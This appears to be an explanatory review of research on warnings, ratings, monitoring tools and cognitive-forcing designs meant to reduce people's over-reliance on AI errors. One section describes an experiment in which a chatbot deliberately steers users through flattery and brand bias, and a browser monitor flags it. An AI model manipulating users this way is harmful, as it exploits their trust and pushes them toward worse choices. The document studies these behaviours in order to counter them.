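Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take steps to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training. Both versions focus on people who work with AI, not on everyone who uses a chatbot at home. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that staff must catch, so an organisation could provide a course without finding out whether its staff notice more errors.

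The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international study of 15-year-olds. The test should measure differences between countries, and between pupils from richer and poorer families, better than self-ratings do. It won't show which lessons work unless researchers can compare similar pupils who did and didn't receive them. It also won't cover adults.

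## Do warnings, incentives and redesigned tools work better than lessons?

Some warnings and ratings shown during use lead people to accept fewer of an AI system's errors, but there is little evidence that they work better than lessons. Designs that make people think before seeing the AI's answer looked promising at first but have done badly in several recent tests. All these measures act while people are using the AI, so they don't depend on people remembering what they have learned.

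### A traffic light for each answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial of 72 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, tested two cues together: a statement of the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, derived from three other models. The cues raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points, about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to planted errors in the earlier trial, though the two trials may not be directly comparable.

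The rating is probably the more useful cue, because doctors can use it to decide which answers to check. A general accuracy figure is the same for every answer, right or wrong.

But the rating can itself be wrong. A rating based on agreement between models would have exposed the problem when three leading LLMs failed the film question about Monica's car, because they gave three different answers. If all the models make the same mistake, though, the light will be green and the doctor may not check at all.

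Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong answers, and doctors reject every red answer and trust every green one. A doctor who catches 20% of errors alone and one who catches 50% would both catch 70%. If the light turned red for only 40% of wrong answers, the weaker doctor would improve from 20% to 40%, but the stronger one would drop from 50% to 40%. So ratings could narrow the gap between people while making the best checkers worse. Doctors would also reject right answers whenever the light was wrongly red, and we can't tell from an average score how often that happened.

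### Warnings before people start

A general warning takes much less work than rating every answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people, who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on the first 60 pictures and was always wrong about one type, which made up ten of the 60. Participants judged the last 25 pictures without it.

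In the first experiment, some people read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged pictures of the type that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and message | With AI advice | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
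| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1, no message | 29% | 19% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3, warning but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The "20% wrong" message more than halved errors compared with no message. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, but the difference between those two messages could easily be due to chance.

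The general warning reduced errors by about 13 points in the second experiment but only 3 in the third. Both estimates are imprecise, so they conflict less than they seem to. Roughly combining them gives a reduction of about 9 points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 16.

The warning prevented some errors, but far more remained. In the third experiment, people who had the AI and the warning made eight times as many errors as people who worked without AI. Afterwards, 85% of them said they had detected mistakes by the AI. Anyone could check its advice by looking at the picture, so many people seem to have deferred to an AI they knew was unreliable.

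The warning did not make people reject good advice. In the third experiment, on the hardest pictures that the AI got right, people who used the AI made errors 5% of the time with a warning and 3% without one, compared with 13% for people who had no AI. But they could see the answer for themselves, and a warning might make people reject more good advice when they can't check it.

### Warnings when the AI goes wrong

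*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that monitors a chatbot and alerts the user to flattery, brand bias and other kinds of manipulation. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points. The table shows how often they followed the chatbot's steering.

| Help | Steered recommendations followed |
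|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing with a written exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning without a written reply was reliably better than no help. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that was worse rated and more expensive, compared with 13% of those who got this warning.

The briefing was similar to a short lesson, so this experiment comes close to comparing a lesson with a warning directly. The warning group did about 6 points better, but with only about 30 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

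The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged one, and the warnings didn't reliably change that. People who scored higher on the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, which measures how well they recognise fake headlines, flagged slightly more messages but followed the chatbot's steering about as often as everyone else. That skill may therefore do little to protect people from a manipulative chatbot.

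The tool also made mistakes, and its judgements matched the planned manipulation only about 80% of the time. The researchers counted only steered recommendations, so the results can't show whether false alarms put people off good recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with wearable fact-checkers in which mistaken alerts led people away from accurate information. They also cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

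Paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback helped in the "cognitive surrender" experiments, but both are hard to do in ordinary use because someone must already know the right answer.

### Letting a chatbot check the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people rely on AI to check news. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, presented at a conference in 2026, followed 67 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for four weeks.

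Participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged four news items, two of them fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by an average of 21 percentage points. However, they did 15.3 points worse on the new items in the last session than in the first, and the whole decline came from fake items.

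MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes this as a decline from before the study started. Even in the first session, people judged the new items after using the chatbot. Their accuracy at the beginning of each session is a better sign of lasting harm. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, a drop that could be due to chance.

The study also had no group that judged news without AI, so people may have done worse because they were tired or bored. Vicente and Matute's third experiment did include a group that worked without AI, so it is stronger evidence that AI can affect people's judgement after they stop using it. But the participants who had used AI in that experiment were repeating the AI's errors. Rani and colleagues had removed the six news items that their AI misjudged, so their participants had few errors to copy.

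The MIT researchers recommend designing AI to act "as a coach, versus as a crutch", asking guiding questions and gently challenging people who are going wrong instead of giving them the answer. They didn't test this design against another. They found that people whose chatbot happened to ask more guiding questions were better at recognising fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they tended to do slightly worse while using the chatbot.

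Guiding questions had an even stronger link (0.46) with how well people recognised fakes before using the chatbot in each session. The chatbot may have asked more of these questions when people were already good at the task. An earlier experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite is better evidence that questions help. People in that experiment judged information better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback.

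### Answering before the AI does

Other designs, known as cognitive forcing, require people to think before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by giving their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three such designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that people also followed less of the AI's correct advice. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from general suspicion of the AI.

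Answering first didn't help in a medical experiment. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer ended up with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. By a rough calculation, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that answering first helped. Those participants' initial answers were more accurate than their final ones, so they must have abandoned some right answers after seeing the AI's wrong advice. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become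 less reliable.

The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests. Schlicker and colleagues suggest this may have made participants doubt themselves instead of the AI. The general accuracy statement in the Pakistani trial could have the same effect if the model began to fail.

Asking people questions about an AI's plan has had unclear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

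The paper concludes that looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. The group that did this performed reliably better than the group considering changes, but not reliably better than the group with no extra questions. It also had the lowest rate of under-reliance, though this could be due to chance.

A further analysis in the paper seems to show that looking for assumptions made people less accurate than having no extra questions, but the researchers may have accidentally swapped right and wrong answers. The same analysis makes tasks with errors look easier, when people actually did worse on them. It is therefore poor evidence that the questions did harm.

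Letting people choose when to see an AI's advice doesn't solve the problem either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who could ask for the advice were no more accurate overall than people who saw it automatically. When they didn't ask, they did better if the AI would have been wrong and worse if it would have been right. When they did ask, they were more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

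### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also provide information without recommending an answer. One version, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives the user evidence for and against each possibility.

Some of the clearest support comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions remained unbiased. However, people who largely ignore such flags would also miss the benefit of a good AI.

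In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants handling simulated medical emergencies ranked AI-provided information as more helpful than no AI, whether or not it came with a recommendation. Those rankings don't show whether the participants' decisions were more accurate.

The simplest way for a chatbot to provide evidence is to list sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a 2025 experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers and were more confident in their own answers when the LLM listed sources.

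Evidence probably helps most when it makes an answer easy to check. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* found in five experiments with 731 people that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this pattern. It used route-finding puzzles and spelling and grammar corrections to test whether showing people part of a solution would make them think harder. Partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better.

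### Do people who enjoy thinking gain most?

In *To Trust or to Think*, cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes earlier research with a similar result for explanations without a recommendation.

A 2026 study cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In it, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce a biased AI's influence on them, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Ghosh and colleagues found no clear link between need for cognition and accuracy, but that result doesn't show who benefited from their questions.

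The early finding has held up so far, although few experiments have tested it. It suggests that forcing could widen existing gaps, because people with a low need for cognition were already more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Experience may matter less, since it made no difference to Schlicker and colleagues' results.

Ratings and brief warnings require less effort than forcing, so they might do more to help people who dislike effortful thinking. Testing this would require a much larger experiment than the one by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. It would have to include both right and wrong advice, to show whether those people became better at telling the two apart or just followed the chatbot less.
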